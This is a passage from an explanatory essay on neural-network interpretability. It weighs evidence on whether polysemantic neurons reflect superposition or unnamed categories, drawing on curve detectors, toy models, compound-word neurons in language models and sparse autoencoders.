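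The neuron also responds a little to straight edges, so it might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles. The activation rose when either arm of the angle lined up with part of the preferred curve, and it was highest when the whole angle came closest to that curve. They then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from an angle into an arc, and the neuron fired more strongly as the shapes became rounder. The drawings suggest that the neuron responds to lines and corners only as poor examples of curves, although a judge with separate labels for lines, corners and curves might count three meanings.

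Curve detectors also have a weak preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues offer several explanations without favouring any. The preference may be part of detecting curves, because many curves in the modern world have such lines, such as the markings around a clock face. It might also let the neurons help detect fur in some contexts, which would be a second use.

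The researchers also tested the whole family of curve detectors by rotating a photograph that excited one of them. That detector's activation gradually fell, and the detector for the next orientation began to fire. One description in which only the angle changes therefore predicts the behaviour of ten neurons, which would be hard to do with an imagined theme. The ten leave some gaps between their orientations. InceptionV1 also has "double curve detectors", which respond to curves at two orientations and help to fill the gaps, and Gorton (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the model. Whether a double curve detector has one meaning or two depends on whether the judge treats all curves as one category or distinguishes their orientations.

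### Seven arguments that a neuron has one meaning

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for curve detectors, and they recommend the same arguments as a general toolkit for testing what a neuron responds to. Some of the seven are much better than others at revealing a neuron's second meaning.

| Argument | What researchers do | Could it expose a second meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Compute inputs that make the neuron fire as strongly as possible | Yes, if the second trigger is about as strong as the first |
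| Dataset examples | Look at real images across the range of activations | Yes, if the dataset contains the second trigger |
| Synthetic examples | Draw images that vary the proposed property | Only if they also draw rival shapes, such as angles |
| Joint tuning | Rotate an image and see whether neighbouring detectors take over | Hardly, as it tests what the family has in common |
| Feature implementation | Read from the weights how earlier neurons produce the response | Yes, since a second trigger needs inputs of its own |
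| Feature use | Check which later neurons rely on this one | Yes, if some of them have nothing to do with curves |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour | Hardly, as the copy need only match the known behaviour |

The last three arguments rely on the circuit, meaning the features involved and the weights that connect them. Earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation excite a curve detector at each point along the curve, and those with an opposing orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second trigger in the weights, but they don't know what many of the smaller weights do. The later neurons that rely on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) ran the handwritten test by building a network by hand whose curve neurons respond to drawn curves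 much as the natural ones do, over a range of sizes and orientations.

A truly polysemantic neuron could pass several of these tests. For example, drawings of cats would excite a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, just as they would excite one that responds only to cats. Most of the evidence that curve detectors have only one meaning therefore comes from the other four rows: the feature visualizations, the photographs, the incoming weights and the later uses. Olah and colleagues accept that curve detectors might have some other trigger, but conclude that it would have to be rare or weak.

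They also say that feature visualization and dataset examples together make a strong case. Researchers will probably go further for only a few neurons, since studying ten took months. The methods are good at confirming a guess, but most of them can't be used without one, because a researcher can't draw test images or check a family of neurons until somebody has proposed a category.

### A cup rim and a change of texture

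Researchers sometimes find the right label for a neuron only after further study. Neuron 406 in layer 4a, the layer after 3b, first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves. When Cammarata and colleagues tested it with curves at every angle, it also showed what they call "confusing secondary behavior" at two other angles. They then looked at photographs and saw that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

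Of the neurons these researchers studied, this one best fits the missing-category explanation. A tilted circle looks like an oval, and an oval's outline curves in several directions, so a test using only isolated curves could easily produce several separate responses. The test images acted as a label set. They contained only curves, so the neuron could only be described as responding to one curve or several. The missing category was familiar, since anyone can recognise the rim of a cup, but the researchers had just been studying a layer full of abstract shapes and weren't yet thinking about objects. They give the neuron as an example of how interpretability "can be subjective". Their only evidence for the new description is the photographs, so it has much less support than the description of 3b:379.

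Researchers have tested another unexpected category, *high-low frequency detectors*, more fully. These neurons fire when one side of their patch has a fine, busy pattern and the other side has a coarse or smooth one. ("Frequency" here means how closely spaced a pattern's details are.) *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in layer 3a of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues say these neurons confused them at first but seem simple in retrospect.

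Their confusion is understandable. Photographs that strongly activate one of these neurons show, among other things, the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, the brushed metal beside an MP3 player's shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. As objects, these have no more in common than cradles, buses and fire escapes. The neuron also fires where the texture changes but no object ends, so it isn't just detecting objects in front of a blurred background, as one might guess.

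The evidence for the right description resembles the evidence for curves. Feature visualizations kept the contrast between fine and coarse patterns even with a diversity term. When the researchers drew patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. The researchers also analysed the incoming weights with a technique that splits a large table of numbers into a few simpler parts, and found that the same two groups of earlier neurons supply all fifteen detectors. One group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. The fine group excites each detector on one side, and the coarse group excites it on the other.

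The next layer uses the contrast as a single signal. Of the 20 neurons in layer 3b with the strongest connections from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries, and the others include detectors of textures and line-like shapes. Many of these neurons respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine pattern. If something counts as a single concept because later layers reuse it, this contrast plausibly counts as one.

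The detectors are good evidence that networks learn categories researchers don't expect and that single neurons can encode them. They are weaker evidence that anyone mistakes such neurons for polysemantic ones. Olah and colleagues say only that they were confused by the neurons, not that they classified them as polysemantic.

The researchers also had all the words they needed. "Fine on one side and coarse on the other" is plain English, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that photographers already call the look of an out-of-focus area *bokeh*. But the researchers hadn't thought that a neuron might respond to this contrast.

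### A similar preference in mouse cortex

The objection that people can always invent a phrase to tie odd examples together is weaker when the phrase fits neurons in many separate networks than when it fits only one neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar families of neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Likely candidates also appear in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

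In 2020, Olah and colleagues mentioned that some neuroscientists thought brains might have such detectors too. Ding, Tran and colleagues have since found something close to this in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026; first preprint 2023). They recorded thousands of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. They then trained an artificial network to predict each cell's response to any picture.

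This model let them do for a brain cell roughly what feature visualization with a diversity term does for an artificial neuron. For each cell, they computed 20 images that were as different from each other as possible, but that were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the cell's best image. When they showed these images to the same mice, the average response was about 75% of the response to the best image. The images therefore did excite the cells, though somewhat less than predicted.

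For many cells, the images had two parts, one with a fixed pattern and one that could contain any portion of a particular texture. The cells preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part in 76.5% of cases. The researchers also replaced the birds and backgrounds in a set of photographs with striped patterns, and used their model to predict which pictures would excite each cell most. For 39.2% of the cells, the top predicted picture had a boundary where only the fineness of the stripes changed. For 21.6%, only their direction changed, and for 38.3%, both did.

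Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, but the mouse cells need a specific pattern in the coarser part, while the detectors in InceptionV1 seem to accept coarse patterns in general. The stripe results also come from the predictive model, not from recordings. In the abstract of their April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the researchers suggested that universal representations govern both kinds of system. In the published version, they say only that the preference may be a common feature. Even this more cautious claim makes it hard to dismiss the category as a phrase people invented to make sense of InceptionV1.

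### Baseballs or stripes

A wrong label can still make a neuron look as if it responds to only one thing. *Feature Visualization* (2017) compares photographs with computed images for four neurons in layer 4a. Going by the photographs, one neuron seems to respond to baseballs, but the computed image suggests stripes, perhaps from the stitching. The possible labels for the other three neurons are animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky.

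In each pair, both descriptions name one coherent thing. Someone who settled on "baseball" would have been wrong about the category but right that the neuron responded to only one. If the dataset had contained as many striped shirts as baseballs, however, the top-activating examples would have included both sports equipment and clothing, and the same person might have called the neuron polysemantic. Whether a missing category makes a neuron falsely appear polysemantic can therefore depend on the photographs in the dataset, even if the neuron and the labels stay the same.

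Another neuron in that layer, 4a:143, comes closer to this situation. A single computed image suggested that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a diversity term produced several images, some without eyes and one with curves running the wrong way for a head. *Feature Visualization* concludes that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. Its top photographs include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. The label "fur-like texture" covers both the dog heads and the spoon, which sound like a mixture when listed as objects.

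Feature visualization can itself bias the evidence in these disputes, though. Without restrictions, the optimization produces meaningless noise that strongly excites the neuron, so researchers have to push it towards more natural images. Some ways of doing this suppress fine detail, including detail the neuron responds to. The diversity term can also add things unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes. This is a problem for 4a:143, where the presence or absence of eyes was part of the argument.

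### From chosen cases to a rate

None of these neurons came from a random sample. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors because they are easy to study. In the other cases, somebody eventually thought of a good description, and an article is less likely to mention a neuron that remained a puzzle. Mu and Andreas used a random sample but spent far less effort on each neuron. No study combines random selection with tests as thorough as those for 3b:379, presumably because such tests take months for each family of neurons.

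Most of the cases also come from layers 3a, 3b and 4a, where neurons respond to shapes and textures. Everyday language has fewer ready names for these than for objects, so missing categories are probably more common there than in later layers. Bau and colleagues' test with human raters supports this, since the automatic labels did much worse in the lowest layer than in the highest. Generalizing from these cases to a whole network would therefore probably overstate how common missing categories are. Proposed categories are also harder to check in later layers. Drawing a curve at a new angle is quick, but showing a neuron a dog's head from every side requires a three-dimensional model.

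After thousands of hours of studying neurons, Olah and colleagues say that the ones that seem mysterious at first usually have a simple explanation. Their experience gives the claim weight, but it is an impression rather than a count, and they don't extend it to every neuron. When the 2017 article applied the diversity term to a neuron in layer 5a, the images all showed balls of various kinds, but for 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, they showed cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, with plenty of practice at finding unexpected categories, Olah and colleagues still called that neuron polysemantic.

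## Why think that neurons really do mix unrelated features?

Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, is the usual example of a neuron that really mixes unrelated features. It is hard to explain by a missing category, because Olah and colleagues could describe it in any words they liked instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. They still rejected the idea that it responds to some subtle property shared by cats and cars.

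AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, uses sleekness as an example of a property that cats and cars might share. If the neuron responded to sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should excite it too, and images computed to excite it should sometimes contain them. The computed images in *Feature Visualization* show cats, foxes and cars. AISafety.info reports that experiments on neurons like this one found only cats and cars, though it doesn't name the experiments. The foxes suggest that the list is slightly longer, but they are only weak evidence for sleekness, since a fox's face looks a lot like a cat's.

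A computed image also doesn't have to contain a whole cat or car. If the neuron responded only to a certain curve or sheen, the optimization could have produced that alone. Instead it produced whiskers, furry legs and car fronts. The diversity term may have exaggerated the separation between the cat and car features, but a car front seems too large a detail for it to have added on its own.

A short list of labels can't explain why 4e:55 seems to mix unrelated features. The neuron could still encode one category, but only if people fail to see that category even in images built to bring it out. The connections inside the network give a further reason to doubt this.

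### Cars among the dog detectors

Layer 4c of InceptionV1, two layers before 4e, has a neuron that detects cars. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a dedicated car detector.

The network had therefore separated cars from other things before it combined them with dogs. The later neurons get their car signal from a neuron that already responds to cars in particular, so the connection can be explained without the shared property of dogs and cars that a missing category would require. Olah and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and suggest that it lets the network use fewer neurons for cars and keep the rest for more important tasks.

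But separate inputs don't prove that a neuron mixes unrelated features. The dog-head neuron also joins two separate pathways, and a cutlery neuron might combine signals from separate detectors of forks, knives and spoons. A later layer can use a cutlery neuron as it is, but it has to separate cars from dogs again before it can use either. Olah and colleagues say that a later layer can do this accurately as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They explain the principle but don't trace the separation through the weights, and they don't trace the inputs of 4e:55 in the same way.

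### A worked example with four dog neurons

In a hypothetical layer, four neurons each detect one type of dog: terriers, hounds, spaniels and poodles. Each type raises its own neuron to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The layer has no fifth neuron for its fifth feature, cars, so a car raises all four neurons to 0.5.

A neuron in the next layer can recover the car signal by multiplying each of the four activations by 0.5 and adding the results. The last column of the table shows its output if it then subtracts 0.5, replaces negative values with zero, and doubles the answer.

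| Picture | Terrier, hound, spaniel, poodle neurons | Car readout | Adjusted readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dogs nor cars | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A terrier | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A terrier and a hound | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A terrier and a car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

A terrier alone produces half the reading that a car does. This leakage from one feature into another's readout is called interference, and here the adjustment removes it. But the adjustment can't help when two dogs appear together, because a terrier and a hound produce exactly the same reading as a car. So the code works only if pictures rarely contain two of these types of dog.

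The next layer can also recover the dogs. To detect terriers, it can take the terrier neuron's activation and subtract a third of the sum of the other three neurons' activations. This gives 1 for a terrier, with or without a car next to it, and 0 for a car alone.

Using more neurons makes the interference weaker. Suppose a car raised 100 dog neurons to 0.1 each, and the readout multiplied each by 0.1 and added the results. A car would still give 1, but a single dog would give only 0.1, so a picture would need ten different types of dog to produce the same readout as a car.

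Superposition can make a neuron seem to respond to fewer features than it does. A researcher looking at the terrier neuron's top-activating examples would see terriers and probably call it a terrier detector, but at half the maximum activation they would find cars. A larger vocabulary of labels would not help, because the neuron fires on cars only as part of a code that uses all four neurons. In the version with 100 neurons, cars would raise each neuron to a tenth of its maximum, and the researcher could easily mistake that activation for noise.

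### What training produces in a toy model

Nobody trained the four dog neurons, so the example shows only that such a code could work. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces codes like this in very small networks. Their basic model takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, compresses it into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

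*W* is a table of weights with one column per feature. Each column is that feature's direction, meaning how much the feature changes each of the *m* numbers in *h*. Multiplying *h* by *Wᵀ* uses the same weights to estimate the features, *b* adds a constant to each estimate, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Substituting the first line into the second gives *x′* = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*).

The entries of *WᵀW* measure how much the features' directions overlap. If two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), their overlap is zero and neither feature interferes with the other. But *m* numbers can represent at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions, so if the network stores more than *m* features, some of them must interfere.

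Elhage and colleagues generated the data themselves. Each feature was zero with a set probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They made some features more important by penalizing errors on those features more heavily during training.

In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

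In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, neighbouring directions have an overlap of about 0.31, and the others have an overlap of about −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the initial readings for the four absent features are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative *b* reduces the other two. Without ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more than *m* features.

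The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sparsity matters. Two features are each present (1) or absent (0), and the network stores both in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A positive result means the first is present, and a negative result means the second is. This encoding fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and both read as absent.

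If each feature is independently present with probability *p*, both are present with probability *p*². The network makes two errors when both are present, so its average squared error is 2*p*². A network that stored only the first feature and always read the second as absent would have an average squared error of *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half. If each feature is present one time in 20, sharing gives an error of 0.005 instead of 0.05.

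Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost orthogonal directions in a space can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of features a network can recover grows more slowly. Using results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, they find that this number is limited to a multiple of the number of dimensions, and that the multiple is larger when the features are sparser.

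In this basic model, the numbers in *h* aren't really neurons, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match wouldn't change the network's behavior. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons. With ten features and five neurons, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became sparser, and some networks had both kinds.

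They also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, much like the invented terrier neuron. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would look like a single category, while those that activate it more weakly would look like a mixture.

The features in these experiments were random numbers drawn independently, so they had no shared property to name. Some neurons still responded to several of them. Polysemantic neurons can therefore form without any hidden category, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which findings from their toy models generalize to real networks.

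"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that depended on one another. The networks tended to let features interfere if they never occurred together, and to give them orthogonal directions if they always did. When there wasn't enough room for orthogonal directions, the networks merged each pair into a single feature that measured the sum. A judge with a separate word for each feature in a merged pair would count two features where the network had kept only one. So even the leading model of superposition allows for some neurons that fit the missing-category explanation.

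### Compound words in language models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in trained language models. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a feature from the activations of only a few neurons. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The superposition experiment used 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different when they appear separately. A Pythia model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens, so it has to combine them to represent the phrase. Such phrases are ideal candidates for superposition because there are far too many for each to have its own neuron. Also, only one two-word phrase can end at any given point in a text, so two can't be present at once and interfere.

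For each compound, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that fired on the two words together but not on either word with a different partner. They found many that seemed almost perfect. But when they ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One of these was the "prime factors" neuron, whose top examples were mostly German.

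They then looked at three neurons in the same layer that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on other things, sometimes more strongly. But when they added the three activations, the total for "social security" was almost perfectly separated from the totals for all the other token combinations they observed. They give similar examples from the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model for all 21 compounds.

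A rough calculation shows why adding the neurons works. Suppose each of three neurons fires on one phrase in a thousand, chosen at random. Only about one phrase in a billion will excite all three by chance, so a phrase that reliably excites all three will stand out.

This doesn't quite rule out a missing category. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer players. Each neuron would have a single meaning, and their sum would pick out people who fit all three. The three neurons for "social security" might likewise each encode a broad category that nobody has named, and the phrase might belong to all three. We can't distinguish this from superposition by looking at the sum alone.

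The main evidence against such categories is that the phrases that excite a single neuron seem to have little in common. The weights provide some further support. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that neurons storing many phrases in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which would stop them from firing unless several inputs activated them at once. They found this pattern mostly in early layers, and their analysis suggests that the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest. But a very selective detector of one category might need similar weights, so the pattern is only supporting evidence.

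Other neurons, mainly in the middle layers, seemed to have a single meaning. One fired on French text. Fixing a French neuron at zero in the smallest model raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average and barely affected other text. The researchers consider it extremely hard to prove that any of these neurons is monosemantic, because a neuron could have a second trigger too rare to show up in a sample. InceptionV1 seems to follow the opposite pattern, with many single-meaning neurons in its early layers and its best-known mixed neuron much later, so depth alone is a poor guide to whether a neuron is mixed.

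### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

How many features annotators count depends on the categories they use. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) largely avoids this problem by starting from tokens, because the list of tokens is fixed in advance. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so if each token has its own direction, some of the directions have to overlap.

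They adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and found that, when a network stores all its features in superposition, the average squared overlap between the features' directions is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves both the interference and the error it causes. They then analysed four families of open language models and report that all showed strong superposition and matched these predictions.

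This is good evidence that language models store more features than they have dimensions. It is weaker evidence about neurons, because the space that holds the tokens is like *h* in the basic toy model, where no individual dimension has to mean anything. The match between error and width is also indirect evidence, since several other theories predict that error falls with size in a similar way.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for traces of superposition in the connections between features. If features overlap, some connections between them should serve no purpose and result only from the overlap. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks on the same kind of data from different random starting points. Only the useful connections agreed across the two networks.

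They report that a trained one-layer language model had shown a similar pattern, although that comparison relied on features extracted with a sparse autoencoder. Accidental overlap would explain this pattern better than an unnamed category would, because we would expect a connection that reflected a real property of the data to appear each time a network was trained. The three describe their results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

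The pairings may not be random, however. Elhage and colleagues found that which features share space depends strongly on which ones occur together in the data, so two networks trained on similar data might mix the same unrelated features. This slightly weakens an argument for categories such as the high-low frequency contrast, since finding the same odd neuron in several networks doesn't prove that it has one meaning.

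Overlap can also be a sign that features are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models use overlapping directions to encode relations between features. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features that people had rated. If the paper is right, some features share neurons because they are related, and a judge who sees no connection may have missed it.

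### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers often treat polysemanticity, a neuron's response to unrelated features, as evidence for superposition, a claim about how the network stores its features. Barez and colleagues warn that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't show that superposition caused them, and that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between polysemanticity and superposition with two features stored in two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron. If one rotates the two feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. One neuron might output 0.71 times their sum and the other 0.71 times their difference. Both neurons are now polysemantic, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers both exactly. Under the definition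 they use, this isn't superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that neurons stay polysemantic when features are orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons.

Features in real networks could fail to line up with neurons for various reasons. A ReLU on each neuron encourages this alignment but doesn't force it. AISafety.info also mentions research on "incidental polysemanticity", which found that a network's random starting weights can leave a constant fraction of its neurons polysemantic.

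A neuron can seem polysemantic even when it encodes one quantity and the network has spare capacity. Suppose a network has to compute a rectangle's area from its width *w* and height *h*. Its neurons can't multiply two inputs directly, but the network can use the identity *wh* = ((*w* + *h*)² − (*w* − *h*)²)/4 and approximate each square with several neurons. Some of those neurons will fire whenever *w* + *h* is large enough. A judge who has only the labels "wide" and "tall" will see such a neuron fire on wide rectangles and on tall ones, and may report two features. But the neuron encodes a single quantity, half the perimeter, for which the judge has no label.

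The missing-category explanation is therefore partly compatible with superposition. A network could use superposition heavily and still have some neurons with a single meaning that people misread. Even if superposition turned out to be rare, neurons would still be polysemantic where features don't line up with individual neurons.

A common argument, as Gurnee and colleagues put it, is that if a layer of neurons reacts to far more features than it has neurons, the neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether the features counted are categories that annotators distinguish or ones that the network does. Suppose annotators find 300 kinds of thing that excite a layer of 100 neurons. If these belong to 100 broader categories with one neuron each, none of the neurons mixes unrelated features. The argument therefore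 counts against the missing-category explanation only if there is evidence that the network treats the 300 kinds separately. For tokens the evidence is good, because a language model has to distinguish between them whenever it predicts the next one. For cars, the evidence is the clean car detector in layer 4c.

### From some neurons to a particular one

If superposition explains why a neuron fires on both cats and cars, other neurons in the layer should carry the cat and car signals in different proportions, and later layers should combine those neurons to distinguish cats from cars. Things that merely resemble both should have no special effect on the neuron. If the neuron instead encodes one unnamed category, it should also fire on untested members of that category, and later layers should not need to separate cats from cars.

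Superposition also predicts that features sharing a neuron will rarely appear together, since it works best for such features, but rare co-occurrence is weak evidence of a mixture. Cradles, buses and fire escapes rarely appear in the same picture, yet the neuron that fired on them seems to respond to vertical rails. Frequent co-occurrence is stronger evidence against superposition, because two features that often appear together would frequently interfere if they were mixed in one neuron.

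The toy models and the compound words make it very likely that some neurons in trained networks really do mix unrelated features, and in the car circuit people can see the features being combined. But this evidence doesn't show whether any other particular neuron is mixed. Mu and Andreas classed unit 21 of their scene classifier as a mixture of bookcases and fire stations. Superposition would explain that pairing, since the two rarely appear in the same photograph, but it would have seemed to explain the vertical-rails neuron just as well if nobody had looked at the pictures.

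## Does splitting neurons into sparse features settle the matter?

If unit 21 of Mu and Andreas's classifier really mixes bookcases with fire stations, its layer should carry a separate signal for each. Researchers can look for such signals among the latents of a sparse autoencoder. But the layer has 511 other neurons, so it could distinguish bookcases from fire stations even if unit 21 didn't. Even when a puzzling neuron splits into several latents that each have a clear meaning, then, the neuron may not have been a mixture.

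### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. For each token, the 512 activations form a list *x*. An encoder turns *x* into a longer list *f*, which has one number per latent, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

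*x′* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction among the 512 neurons, scaled to have length 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

|*x* − *x′*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero for any given token, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion lists of activations and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

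This training uses no labels. People describe the latents only afterwards, so a gap in their vocabulary can't affect which latents form.

One of the 4,096 latents fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron behaves like this; the one that tracks the latent most closely responds to many languages other than English, and Arabic is only a small part of what it responds to. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent's contribution from the layer, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder has no access to those predictions during training, so the worse predictions are independent evidence that the model uses the Arabic signal.

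Superposition would produce this pattern, so clean latents inside a messy neuron are some evidence that the neuron is a real mixture.

The obvious description of the neuron in this example, however, is text in any language but English. Bricken and colleagues treat it as a mixture, noting that languages are natural candidates for superposition because a text is rarely in two at once. Their decomposition shows that the layer distinguishes Arabic from Korean, but the neuron could still be a detector of non-English text. Another neuron in the same model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and it is much harder to think of a category that covers all four.

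### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to five of the model's early layers and measured how the latents responded to drawn curves of many angles and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect.

The new detectors show that a study of single neurons can miss something as simple as a curve at a particular angle. It is less clear whether the network treats each angle as a separate feature. A curve at an in-between angle may weakly excite the neurons on either side, and a latent that combined those two neurons would seem to detect the in-between angle.

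The autoencoders also split some neurons that researchers had been unable to describe. For example, Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 in the network's second layer. The autoencoders split it into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, for colour contrast, and for complex striped patterns. Vision researchers have names for all of these, so the difficulty was probably not a lack of words for the neuron's parts, though it could still have been the lack of a word for what they have in common.

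Neuron 376 in layer 3b was already well described as a boundary detector with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector at the same orientation. Most people would say these two are related, so a neuron can split into clean latents without being polysemantic.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without trying to show how common they are.

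### Ratings of neurons and latents

Bricken and colleagues did measure how latents compare with neurons in general. Co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random selection of both without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the top, and scored 412 activation ranges from 162 neurons and latents.

He first had to form an interpretation, then scored it out of 14 based on his confidence in it, how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, how well it fitted the tokens that the neuron or latent made more likely, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that he couldn't form any hypothesis.

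This difference is large enough to show that latents are far easier to describe than neurons, even though the only rater was one of the researchers. It doesn't explain why neurons are so hard to describe. A neuron that encoded a single category Jermyn had no words for would have scored 0, as would a mixture. Because the scoring rewards specificity, "Arabic script" would also beat "any language but English" even if both descriptions fitted equally well.

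It is also unclear how much a clean latent reveals about the network. To find out, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the latents fired on single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They conclude that the original latents reflect structure the model had learned, beyond the patterns already present in the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that automatic scores may miss this difference.

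In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder, except for its threshold. The encoder determines what each latent fires on. In a third, they trained the directions but kept them close to their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automatic measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

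They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and stored each example as 100 numbers. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best design recovered 43%. So an autoencoder can have latents that are easy to describe and rebuild a layer's activations fairly well without having found the features the network uses. For a claim about a particular neuron, Bricken and colleagues' test of removing the Arabic latent is better evidence than any interpretability score.

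### Apples, sports and scuba divers

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* starts with a single neuron and collects the 100 images that most activate it. It measures how far apart these images are in the activations of the whole layer, groups those closer than a chosen threshold, and averages each group's activations to get a direction called a concept vector.

The researchers tried this on a layer of 2,048 neurons near the end of Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method produced one vector for each. The image they computed to excite the apple vector showed round shapes with a hollow where a stem would go. The image for the sports vector showed large green squares, like playing fields.

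Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures. At the threshold the researchers used, 15, the method produced two vectors for it, one for general underwater scenes such as coral and one for scuba divers. Above about 17, the two groups merged into one. Neuron 35's groups, apples and sports, stayed separate up to about 28. A person would also say coral and scuba divers are more closely related than apples and sports, so the distances seem to track relatedness. But the researchers still have to choose the threshold, and they describe it as a way to make the concepts as fine-grained as the user wants.

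These distances come from the network rather than from anyone's vocabulary, but they depend on all 2,048 neurons, so they can make a single neuron look mixed when it responds to only one thing. A cradle and a bus would be far apart in such a layer because they differ in nearly every way, even if one neuron responded only to the vertical rails they share. The method would then give that neuron separate vectors for cradles and buses. Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation because they also describe the whole layer.

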